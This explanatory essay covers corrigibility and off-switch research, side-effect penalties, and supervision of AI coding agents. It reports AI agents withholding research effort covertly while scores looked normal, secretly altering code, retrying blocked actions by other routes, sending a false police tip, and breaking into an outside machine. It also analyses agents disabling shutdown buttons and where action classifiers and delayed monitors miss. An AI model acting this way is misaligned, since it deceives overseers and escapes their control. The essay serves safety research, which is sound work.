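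*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines a robot that can disobey orders and uses past orders to estimate what the person wants. The paper proves that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise, the robot can do better by sometimes acting on its estimate instead. In the long run, it gains most from disobeying the least reliable people, but it learns more slowly from them because their orders are poorer evidence of what they want.

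That proof assumes the robot has the right model of human preferences. If its model included speed and cost but not noise, an order to stop drilling at night would look like a mistake. Milli and colleagues found in simulations that a robot whose model left out relevant considerations obeyed too little, and could do worse than one that obeyed every order. A robot whose model included irrelevant considerations obeyed more, and still did better than one that always obeyed.

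They also suggest treating early disobedience as a warning sign. A robot that picks the preferences under which the person's orders are most probable should follow nearly every first order it receives. If its model often favors disobeying at the start, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should fall back on obedience. They recommend eventually building robots that judge when to obey, but erring toward obedience while the models are unreliable.

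The worked case shows how much value a robot can lose by being overconfident. Suppose the true probability of the good case is 0.6, but the robot estimates it at 0.99, and the person errs 5% of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9.7 and deferring about 9.4, so it acts. At the true probability, acting is worth −2 and deferring is worth 5.3.

### When each side has different information

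A remote operator may know about a road closure that is missing from a car's map, while the car's sensors detect things the operator cannot see. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) extends the off-switch game to such cases. In its main example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the deletion code is the legacy or the modern type. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff of 0.

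| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the files stay) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person has to answer without knowing whether the code is legacy or modern. The person's best policy is then to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. An assistant can therefore have a reason to bypass its off switch even when the person is rational and they both want the same thing.

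Acting without asking is worthwhile here partly because legacy code loses only 1 unit when it fails on version 2.0. If it lost 4 units, the best plan would be for the assistant to discard legacy code without asking and ask about modern code, which would gain 1.25 units on average. Private information can therefore lead an agent to stop without asking as well as to act without asking.

If the assistant can tell the person which type of code it has, it can defer every time. The person then approves the two good combinations and refuses the others. This gives an average value of (3 + 5)/4 = 2, which is higher than any plan without communication achieves. Garber and colleagues prove that if either side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can decide alone without any loss.

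Partial improvements have less predictable effects. Garber and colleagues construct cases where giving the person more information, or the assistant less, makes the assistant defer less often under the best plan. Allowing limited communication between them can have the same effect. Designers who add a line to a status report should therefore check how it changes the assistant's behavior, even though more information never lowers the best achievable result.

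### Accepting a stop the agent calculates is wrong

In all these games, the robot defers because it calculates that deferring is best, so if the calculation is faulty, the decision to defer is too. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets a stricter requirement. A corrigible agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them, it repairs or reports broken safety measures, and it stays correctable when it modifies itself or builds other agents.

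Soares and colleagues argue that uncertainty about human wishes does not guarantee that an agent will let people turn it off. They imagine an agent built to maximize people's "internal satisfaction", whose programmers expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The agent might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and want to find out. But it would still resist being turned off, because it has no doubts about the method its programmers gave it for working out what is good, even though that method is mistaken.

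Obeying a person's stops can be better overall even though a corrigible agent gives up value whenever it is right and the person is wrong, which is the obvious objection to corrigibility. The result depends on how often the agent is wrong and how much harm its mistakes would do. Suppose an agent obeys 100 stops that it calculates are mistaken. It is right about 90 of them, and obeying those loses 10 units each, or 900 in total. Obeying the other 10 prevents 200 units of harm each, or 2,000 in total. If the agent were right about 99, obedience would lose 990 units and save only 200.

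So the objection is sound for an agent known to be reliable, but reliability is hard to establish. The agent's own confidence is poor evidence, because a flawed agent may be just as confident. People would need an independent record of how disputed stops turned out, and even a long record is weak evidence about a rare error that could do 200,000 units of harm. Until such evidence exists, the case for accepting the stop is strong, provided the stop is safe.

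It is hard to write down a goal that gives an agent no reason to prevent or provoke its own shutdown. Suppose an agent expects 100 units of value if it keeps running and 50 if it shuts down when someone presses a button, and there is a 20% chance of a press. Leaving the button alone has an expected value of 90. If disabling the button uses up 1 unit of value, disabling it is worth 99, so the agent disables it. If the designers raise the reward for shutting down to 150, the agent has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by behaving dangerously.

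Setting the two rewards equal removes both incentives in this simple case, and Soares and colleagues study a correction that keeps the rewards equal as circumstances change. The correction makes the agent indifferent to whether the button is pressed, so the agent will not accept even a tiny loss to ensure that the machines it builds obey shutdown commands.

The correction also rewards the agent for arranging its own shutdown when it gets bad news. Suppose the agent will receive 10 units if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5 units on average. But if the agent builds a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent expects 10 units when the button isn't pressed. The correction gives it the same amount for a shutdown, so building the arm is worth 10 units.

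Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was wide open. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) later described an agent design and proved it corrigible in a broad range of model universes. The proof requires those universes to meet a condition on preserving the agent's reward function, so it does not show that a trained neural network would behave the same way.

### Pessimism, small footprints and asking for help

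Other researchers build caution into how an agent chooses its actions. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that assigns probabilities to many possible models of the world. It selects the most probable models, adding them until their combined probability exceeds a fixed threshold, β. It then chooses the plan whose worst case across those models is best. A mentor, such as a trusted person, can act in its place when the mentor seems likely to do much better or when every plan has a worst case of zero.

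Suppose the drone can take its usual route, worth 0.7, or a new shortcut. One model, with 90% of the probability, predicts that the shortcut is worth 0.9. A second, with 6%, predicts 0.8, and a third, with 4%, predicts a crash, worth 0. If β is 95%, the drone considers only the first two models, which together have 96% of the probability. The shortcut's worst case is then 0.8, so the drone takes it. If β is 97%, the drone also considers the third model, which lowers the worst case to 0, so it keeps to its usual route.

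Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its chance of asking for help falls toward zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause any given kind of event, even if its designers did not think to forbid it. The proof uses a model that matches reality until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Since the event has never happened, no observation can make this model less likely relative to the true one. An agent that considers the model will avoid the event or defer to the mentor.

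The guarantee holds only if the agent is very pessimistic. If the disaster model starts with a probability of one in a million, the proof gives 99% assurance only when β is within one hundred-millionth of 1. Learning under the mentor first can relax this requirement by ruling out other models. The full calculation is still intractable for realistic sets of models, and the agent will avoid unprecedented good events as readily as bad ones.

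Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose a method called attainable utility preservation. Its aim is to keep the agent from changing the world more than its task requires. The designers give the agent a set of extra goals, which can be random, and the agent estimates how well it could achieve each of them after an action and after doing nothing. Its adjusted reward is

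reward − λ × (total change in those abilities) / (total ability after doing nothing),

where λ sets the strength of the caution. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase, so the agent pays a penalty for it even if nobody mentioned vases.

The method penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that hides to avoid being shut down keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds, where an agent could, for example, irreversibly push a crate into a corner or disable its off switch. The full version achieved the best outcome in all five, while an ordinary learning agent did so in two. In the crate world, a version that learned without a built-in model of its surroundings needed only five random extra goals.

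Turner and colleagues prove that the learning process converges, but not that the agent will be safe. Reaching the goal in these worlds earns a reward of 1 and ends the run, which removes every ability the agent had. The change in its abilities then equals their total, so the penalty is λ and the adjusted reward is 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, this reward is negative and the agent never finishes its task.

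In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adjust this setting while the agent works. Several overseers, which can be weaker AI models, score each possible action, and the method penalizes actions whose scores differ greatly from those of a cautious default. The penalty grows after a harmful outcome and shrinks after a safe one, so that the long-run rate of harm approaches a target the user chooses. In tests on software tasks and text-based games, the actual rates closely matched the targets. The method suits errors that people can tolerate at a low rate, but it gives little protection against a single irreparable disaster because it needs to observe some harm to adjust.

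Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, address irreparable errors. They multiply the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step instead of averaging its results. A 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe each day leaves only a 37% chance of avoiding it over 1,000 days.

The agent usually follows its best estimate of what a mentor would do. It asks the mentor when the situation is too different from those in which the mentor has demonstrated the action the agent plans to take. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its estimate. The method assumes that an action the mentor found safe in one situation is probably safe in a similar one.

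Plaut and colleagues prove that even with this assumption, in the worst case, an agent whose rate of asking falls toward zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor could have avoided. But if the mentor's behavior is simple enough to learn by standard methods, the agent's safety approaches the mentor's while its rate of asking approaches zero.

The learning may still take a lot of the mentor's time. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the proven upper limit on the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of measurements that describe a situation. Over a million steps, that gives 100,000 questions if n is 1 and about 720,000 if n is 10. A real agent might ask far fewer, but this isn't proven.

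*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to environments where an action can permanently change what is possible later. These guarantees require a mentor who is safe and available. If a blackout put a whole fleet of cars in an unfamiliar situation, they would all ask for help at once.

### Is there a harmless way to do nothing?

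An agent without a mentor can only act or abstain. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) assume that abstaining is always worth 0, while acting is worth at most 1 and can be arbitrarily bad. They prove that starting by acting, however unfamiliar the situation, can lead to an infinite expected loss. But if every situation is very unfamiliar, no method can guarantee good results, and the agent should always abstain, which means it never learns whether acting would have been safe.

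The off-switch game also gives stopping a value of 0, and attainable utility preservation never penalizes doing nothing. These assumptions are reasonable for a cleaning robot in an empty room. But Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that an agent driving a car on a highway will probably crash if it does nothing. Similarly, the drone over the town would fall if it sent no commands to its motors.

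A penalty on side effects can favor a crash if it is measured against the wrong default. Suppose a car's total ability to achieve its extra goals is 100 if it steers around a bend and 10 if it does nothing and leaves the road. Steering changes the total by 90, which is nine times the total after doing nothing. Multiplying that ratio by a λ of 0.67, the main setting in Turner and colleagues' experiments, gives a penalty of about 6. If steering earns 1 unit of reward, its adjusted reward is about −5, while doing nothing scores 0.

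If the default is instead to brake gently and stay in the lane, it leaves a total of 95. Steering on at normal speed changes this total by only 5, for a penalty of about 0.04, while leaving the road changes it by 85, for a penalty of 0.6. The agent and formula are the same, but the penalty now discourages the crash. Lindner and colleagues call the design of safe defaults for continuously controlled machines an open problem. Overman and Bayati's system lets designers choose the default, but its guarantee still holds only if settings cautious enough to always select the default eventually prevent harm.

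The default, or baseline, also determines what counts as a side effect. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares three baselines. The table shows a problem that each can cause. The door example comes from later work that Lindner and colleagues discuss.

| Baseline | What the agent compares the present with | Possible problem |
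|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | It takes sushi away from a hungry diner, because eating it is irreversible |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | It saves a vase from falling off a conveyor belt, collects its reward, then puts the vase back |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | It leaves a door open, and the wind knocks over a vase |

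With the starting state as the baseline, the agent is penalized for sushi that the diner ate. The inaction baseline avoids this, because the diner would have eaten the sushi anyway. But it counts the unbroken vase as a side effect for as long as the vase survives, because the vase would have broken without the agent. The stepwise baseline penalizes each change only once. An agent that looks ahead is therefore penalized for endangering the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't cancel the penalty.

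The stepwise inaction baseline did best in the grid worlds, where an agent could stand still without harming itself. It is especially dangerous in a moving car, because it compares each action with letting go of the wheel at that moment. A baseline that starts with the car parked is safer, but it does not help an agent that takes over from a human driver at speed.

Lindner and colleagues also describe environments where small actions have large, unpredictable consequences. If moving around changes next month's weather, an agent that can predict this will treat almost every action as having a huge side effect. With a high λ it does nothing, and with a low λ it may ignore serious harm. Better prediction makes the problem worse unless the agent can also tell harmful changes from harmless ones.

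Stopping poses a similar problem for an agent halfway through a task. Soares and colleagues ask what shutting down should mean for an agent that is constructing a building. Halting its heavy machinery immediately could endanger people nearby, while dismantling the unfinished structure would require parts of the agent to keep running for hours or days.

An agent has less reason to let a person switch it off when stopping is unsafe. Suppose that in the worked case the agent has already begun, and switching it off now loses 15 units instead of 0. A rational person would still stop the −20 action, but deferring is now worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 15 = 0 instead of 6. If the person errs with probability ε, deferring is worth −17ε. Continuing without asking is still worth −2, so it is better than deferring once ε exceeds 2/17, or about 12%. Before the agent began, deferring would have been best even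 if the person were wrong up to 43% of the time.

The best time to ask is usually before the first irreversible step. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether AI agents recognize when not to act, notes that this can be difficult because an agent may discover the reason to stop only after it has started using its tools. Designers can reduce the difficulty by arranging the task so that stopping partway does little harm. For example, an agent that moves files to a new disk can copy and check them all before it deletes any originals, so that someone can stop it at any point during the copying without losing a file.

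## AI agents built on language models: blocking, pausing and stopping mid-task

Most AI agents in use today, including coding agents, combine a language model, which decides what to do next, with tools that run commands, edit files or send emails. A supervisor can check each tool call before it runs. If the supervisor refuses a call, usually nothing happens, so no backup controller has to take over, as one would in an aircraft in flight.

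| Intervention | Effect | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Block one action | The agent carries on without it | The agent looks for another route to the same result |
| Ask a person | The action waits for an answer | The person is away, or approves without reading |
| Remove a tool | The agent keeps working with fewer abilities | It may be unable to finish or clean up |
| Pause | The agent freezes with its notes and files intact | Other people change the files in the meantime |
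| End the run | The agent stops for good | Half-finished work stays as it is |
| Undo changes | Files and data return to an earlier state | Nothing that has left the system comes back |

A supervisor can combine these, for example by pausing an agent while a person decides whether to end the run and undo its changes.

### What rollback can and cannot undo

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's work, and rollback means returning to one. Suppose someone stops an agent at a random moment in a four-hour task. Without checkpoints, the agent starts again and loses an average of two hours of work. With a checkpoint every ten minutes, it loses an average of five minutes. If a missed hazard would take 1,000 hours to repair, these checkpoints lower the probability of harm at which stopping becomes worthwhile from 0.2% to about 0.008%.

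But rollback also makes some mistakes easier to repair, which raises the threshold for intervening. If the worst the agent can do is spoil a file that has an older copy, the repair may take ten minutes. Losing five minutes to prevent that is worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake is above 50%. A supervisor should therefore let most reversible actions through and be cautious about actions that rollback can't undo.

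Restoring an agent's files does not withdraw messages it has already sent. Business Today's *Anthropic restricts Claude web access after model submits fake police tip* reports that a Claude agent sent a false homicide tip through the Philadelphia police department's website during automated testing. Restoring files would not reverse a payment either, because a refund is a second transaction and may depend on the recipient's cooperation.

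Stopping can be worse than continuing when an agent is halfway through a data migration. Suppose an agent is moving a shop's orders to a new database, and the supervisor ends the run when 60% have moved. The shop's website may now find some orders in the old database and others in the new one. Restoring the backup from before the migration would erase every order customers have placed since. Someone may have to finish the migration to make the data consistent again.

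Stopping an agent can also leave the cause of the problem in place. Many agents save notes and routines for later use. If one copies a malicious instruction from a web page into its notes, and a second agent builds a routine from those notes, stopping the first agent leaves the instruction active in both the notes and the routine. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, found plenty of work on blocking such instructions but little evidence on repairing the copies, or on whether the problem returns once the agent starts learning again.

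### How Claude Code decides what to block

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which edits a programmer's files and runs commands on their computer. It originally asked the user to approve each command and edit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes a supervisor that makes most of these decisions instead:

1. Tools that only read or search run immediately, as do actions that the user has approved in advance. The supervisor sets aside advance approvals so broad that they would allow almost any command.
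2. Edits to files inside the project also run without a check, because the user can review them in version control, which keeps older copies.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a second language model that judges whether the user authorized the action. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not see the agent's explanations or the text its tools return, so neither can talk it into a bad decision.
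4. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to err toward blocking. If it would block the action, it looks at the same material again and reasons more carefully before it decides.
5. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of getting around the block.
6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the supervisor stops the agent and calls a person. If the agent is running without a user present, the supervisor ends the process.

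The two looks have opposite biases, as Anthropic's tests show.

| Test | First look only | Both looks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed, out of 52 from real sessions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed, out of 1,000 artificial attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look prevents about 95% of the false stops but more than doubles the misses. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second look is worthwhile unless a missed hazard is more than about 780 times as bad as a false stop. A false stop usually sets the agent back by one retry, while a deleted database could take weeks to rebuild. On these figures alone, the supervisor might do better with only the first look.

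With the first look alone, an agent would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 harmless actions, and the user would keep being called to false alarms. With both looks, it would take about 5,000. Anthropic reports that users accepted 93% of the old permission requests and paid less attention as the requests piled up, so a supervisor that calls people too often can make their approval a less reliable safeguard.

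The 17% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions. If those were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorized by the user. A request to tidy up a code change, for instance, does not authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history.

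### Is a person a better supervisor?

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans on 14 August 2026. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, while runs launched by other programs still started with manual approval.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers did not know what the study was measuring, and approving the request did no damage. Testers rejected the command 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked it 937 times (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers rejected only 6 that the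 classifier had allowed.

The testers were working in an artificial project, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose own database was at stake. This may explain part of the gap, but it can't easily explain why they rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Like the technician resetting the drone, they had learned that nearly every alarm was false.

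Users reject only 3% of requests to approve a single action, but they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. These figures don't prove that users read plans more carefully, because plans are more open to disagreement than routine commands. But they do suggest that a supervisor can make better use of a person's attention by asking them to approve the plan once than by asking them to approve each step.

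Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

An outside test of auto mode was much less favorable. As described in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, researchers gave Claude Code four kinds of maintenance task, such as canceling jobs or deleting old branches of a project. The 128 scenarios varied in how precise the request was, how much the action would affect and how risky the setting was. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions that went beyond the user's permission, or 81%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 permitted actions, or about 20%.

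Many of these requests were deliberately vague, so the results do not show how often auto mode fails in ordinary use. But they reveal a weakness that Anthropic's figures could hide. Only 160 of the 253 actions reached the classifier, and it missed 70.3% of the unauthorized ones among them, according to besthub.dev. That works out to 64 misses. The other 51 misses happened because an earlier rule let the actions through unchecked, so changing the classifier's threshold could not have prevented them.

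Better information can reduce both kinds of error. The classifier now checks, for example, whether a command would discard unsaved work and whether an upload's destination is public or private. After such changes, its miss rate on attacks designed by the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

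### Constraints that help an agent finish

In *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, Sohail and Haider (2026) found that a business application left fewer tasks unfinished when they added their own supervisor that blocks actions. The language model can only propose actions from a published list, limited to what the current user is allowed to do. The supervisor checks each proposal before anything changes. If a name matches two records, it prompts the user to choose one, and it can hold sensitive actions until a person approves them.

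Sohail and Haider ran 25 scenarios designed to provoke seven kinds of failure, such as acting in the wrong customer's workspace. With the supervisor, the AI completed 23 tasks and failed to complete the other two, but caused no harm. With safety layers switched off, it completed 17. Both versions were at least 13 times as fast as a person doing the work by hand.

The difference came largely from the error messages. When the supervisor rejected a proposal, it explained what was wrong, and the model usually corrected the mistake. Without the supervisor, the model received generic errors and either retried blindly or reported success when it had failed. Blocking a proposal therefore gave the mission controller useful feedback, whereas cutting a drone's motors does not.

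The application's own checks caught most of the dangerous actions even without the supervisor. They let through two changes to the wrong record, because the user had permission to make such changes and the requests were correctly formed. Only asking the user could have caught these two errors. This supports asking when a request is ambiguous, even if the action looks routine.

The trial is small. If the runs were independent, a gap as large as 23 to 17 would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Zero unsafe actions in 25 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 11%. The explanation for the better completion rate is convincing, but the size of the improvement could be quite different in another application.

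*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested whether coding agents need an enforced limit or only a written one. With a neutral instruction file and no gate to block forbidden requests, agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. With the gate, none did, although it denied requests in only 5 of 90 steps. The agents mostly stayed within their limits, and the study's preset tests were inconclusive for every comparison. But one agent kept retrying the same forbidden action with different credentials, and the gate blocked it seven times. A supervisor that only blocked single actions would have to stop every such attempt, which is a good reason to call a person after a few blocks, as Claude Code does.

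That agent reported the blocked attempts in its final message, but agents seldom asked for help beforehand. Claude Code, for example, asked a person for help in only 11 of 180 steps.

Designers can also tell an agent to stop on its own. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), Bonagiri and colleagues tested 12 language models with simulated tools, instructing them to quit when they weren't confident they could continue safely. Explicit instructions to quit raised the average safety score by 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered the helpfulness score by only 0.03. On this evidence, the instruction is well worth adding. It may work less well when many agents rely on the same few human helpers, as Waymo's cars did in the blackout.

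### Graduated containment

*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a supervisor for companies that run many agents. Its four levels of containment let it restrict an agent without shutting it down. For example, if a bank has cleared a trading agent for small trades and the agent starts preparing one worth millions, the supervisor can withdraw permission for large trades while the agent continues with small ones. Oktenli's partial restrictions on weapons work the same way.

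MI9 monitors an agent more closely the higher it scores on twelve capabilities, each rated from 0 to 3. Four concern autonomy, four the ability to adapt and four the ability to keep information between sessions. Dividing the total by 36 gives an index from 0 to 1. The three groups count equally, so an agent with full marks for autonomy and none for the rest scores only 0.33, in the second-lowest of four tiers. Such an agent could still empty a bank account in a single session, so a company would also need to consider what the agent has access to.

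The supervisor monitors sequences of actions as well as single ones. In one example, an agent starts a bank transfer and a manager has to approve it within 60 seconds. If the manager doesn't approve it in time, the supervisor records a violation and decides how to respond.

Records of events can reach the supervisor late or out of order. Wang and colleagues designed it to miss a violation in such cases rather than raise a false alarm, because they think that halting legitimate work by mistake often does more harm than an occasional miss. That bias is reasonable for an agent that drafts reports, but not for one that makes irreversible transfers. The design may still allow some false alarms. If a manager approved a transfer before the deadline but the record arrived after it, the supervisor would apparently still flag a violation.

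Wang and colleagues report that MI9 had high detection rates and few false alarms in more than 1,000 scenarios. A language model generated the scenarios, so the tests do not show how well MI9 handles behavior the model did not include.

Every level of containment depends on acting in time. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs from public documents how a typical AI company supervises its own coding agents. One concern it identifies is a 30-minute delay in monitoring. An agent that makes a tool call every ten seconds would make 180 calls in that time, so a correct decision to stop it could come too late. Delayed monitoring can find a pattern of bad behavior, but irreversible actions need a check before they run.

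Someone also needs the authority to act on a warning. The public documents name who may expand the use of a model inside the company, but not who may restrict it or who has the power to pause. Carlucci and colleagues conclude only that outsiders cannot check whether companies have such people.

### Giving the agent a way out

Sometimes an agent tries to stop but the system prevents it. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its target during a security exercise, which made the task impossible. It tried to exit eight times without success, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. It then looked for other ways to finish. Its test environment was supposed to be offline but had internet access by mistake, and the agent broke into an outside organization's machine that it mistook for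 part of the exercise.

Anthropic missed this incident when it first searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases, and found it in August while preparing material for outside investigators. A working exit would probably have ended the run before the break-in. The system was biased toward continuing because it had no fallback state that the agent could reach, not because anyone had intended it.

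In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) interpret a pattern in 18 incidents from that year using the sociologist Robert Merton's argument that people under pressure to reach a goal find new means when the approved ones are blocked. Their remedy includes "sanctioned exits", which are approved ways for an agent to give up. They studied only incidents that someone noticed and disclosed, so they can't say how often a blocked agent stops quietly and does no harm. Still, exits are easy to provide. The main danger is that agents will use them too readily, which designers can measure by giving the abandoned tasks to other agents or to people.

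Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, treats excessive caution as a real harm and doesn't assume that an unhelpful answer is safe. Under the constitution, Claude should raise concerns before starting a task rather than abandon it midway, because a half-finished action can do more damage than finishing or never starting. The constitution compares this to a surgeon, who should decline an operation rather than stop partway through. In the shop's migration, the agent should therefore raise its objections before it moves the first order.

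Microsoft's draft code of conduct, from September 2026, focuses more on agents that persist when they should stop. It requires a model to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, an agent should work within an agreed scope and confirm with the user before actions that could have serious side effects.

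The three rules are usually compatible, but they may conflict when an agent discovers a problem halfway through a task. If the only way to finish the migration is to break a rule, Microsoft's draft requires the agent to fail the task, even though this leaves the data in two places. Anthropic's advice about timing no longer helps at that point. The agent can still stop at the next point where the shop works, if there is one, and tell someone exactly what remains undone. These documents describe intended behavior, which training does not guarantee, so a supervisor still has to check what the agent does. The supervisor also cannot assume that the agent will accept its decisions, for reasons identified in research on corrigibility.

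### When an agent stops without telling anyone

In section 5.2.2 of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed a stop that nobody noticed for three days. The company had assigned a group of Claude agents to look for training data that seems harmless to monitors but makes a model misaligned, in order to learn how to defend against it. The agents shared a notebook and sent their results to an automatic scoring program, and researchers mostly watched the scores.

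*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the website yage.ai, describes how one agent recorded a concern that the work amounted to getting data past safety monitoring. The agent acknowledged that the research was legitimate, but decided to stop looking for new techniques and only refine existing ones. It wrote this decision in the notebook, and other agents read it and did the same. The scores continued to look normal. Three days later, someone noticed that progress was slower than expected, opened the notebook and found the refusal.

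The agents had in effect put part of the mission on hold while appearing to continue it. A supervisor that checks each action for danger cannot detect this, because refining an old technique is safe. The scoring program could not detect it either, because the agents were still submitting results that scored well. The only evidence was slow progress and a note that nobody had read.

Anthropic was troubled that agents could hold back effort on safety research without people noticing, and that the behavior spread from one agent to the next. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, is more sympathetic to the agents. A cautious agent might reasonably decline to invent new ways to make models misaligned, thezvi argues, and it is not obvious that Anthropic should want Claude to agree. On this view, the failure was in the process. An agent that is going to refuse should say so openly, and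 it needs to be free to refuse.

Both concerns can be right. Whether the agents should have refused depends on how sure they could be that the request was legitimate, but hiding a refusal is worse than announcing it either way. An open refusal would have let a researcher correct it within minutes if it was a mistake, or would have alerted them to a real problem with the task if it was justified. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should be open when it declines and should not pass off weaker work as its best. OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar rule.

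The agents in Anthropic's experiment wrote their decision down, which made them much easier to catch than agents that left no note would have been. But in simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), reported in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, some models secretly changed code or mislabeled transcripts. The simulations show that models can behave this way, but they don't measure how often models do so in real work.

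A company can make open refusal easier by letting agents mark part of a task as declined and alerting a person when they do. It should not automatically restart the agent until one complies, because that would select for agents that comply or hide their refusal. It also needs a check that does not rely on the agent's own report, such as a count of the new techniques the agents have tried. In this case, the simpler measure of having someone read the notebook once a day would also have revealed the refusal within a day.
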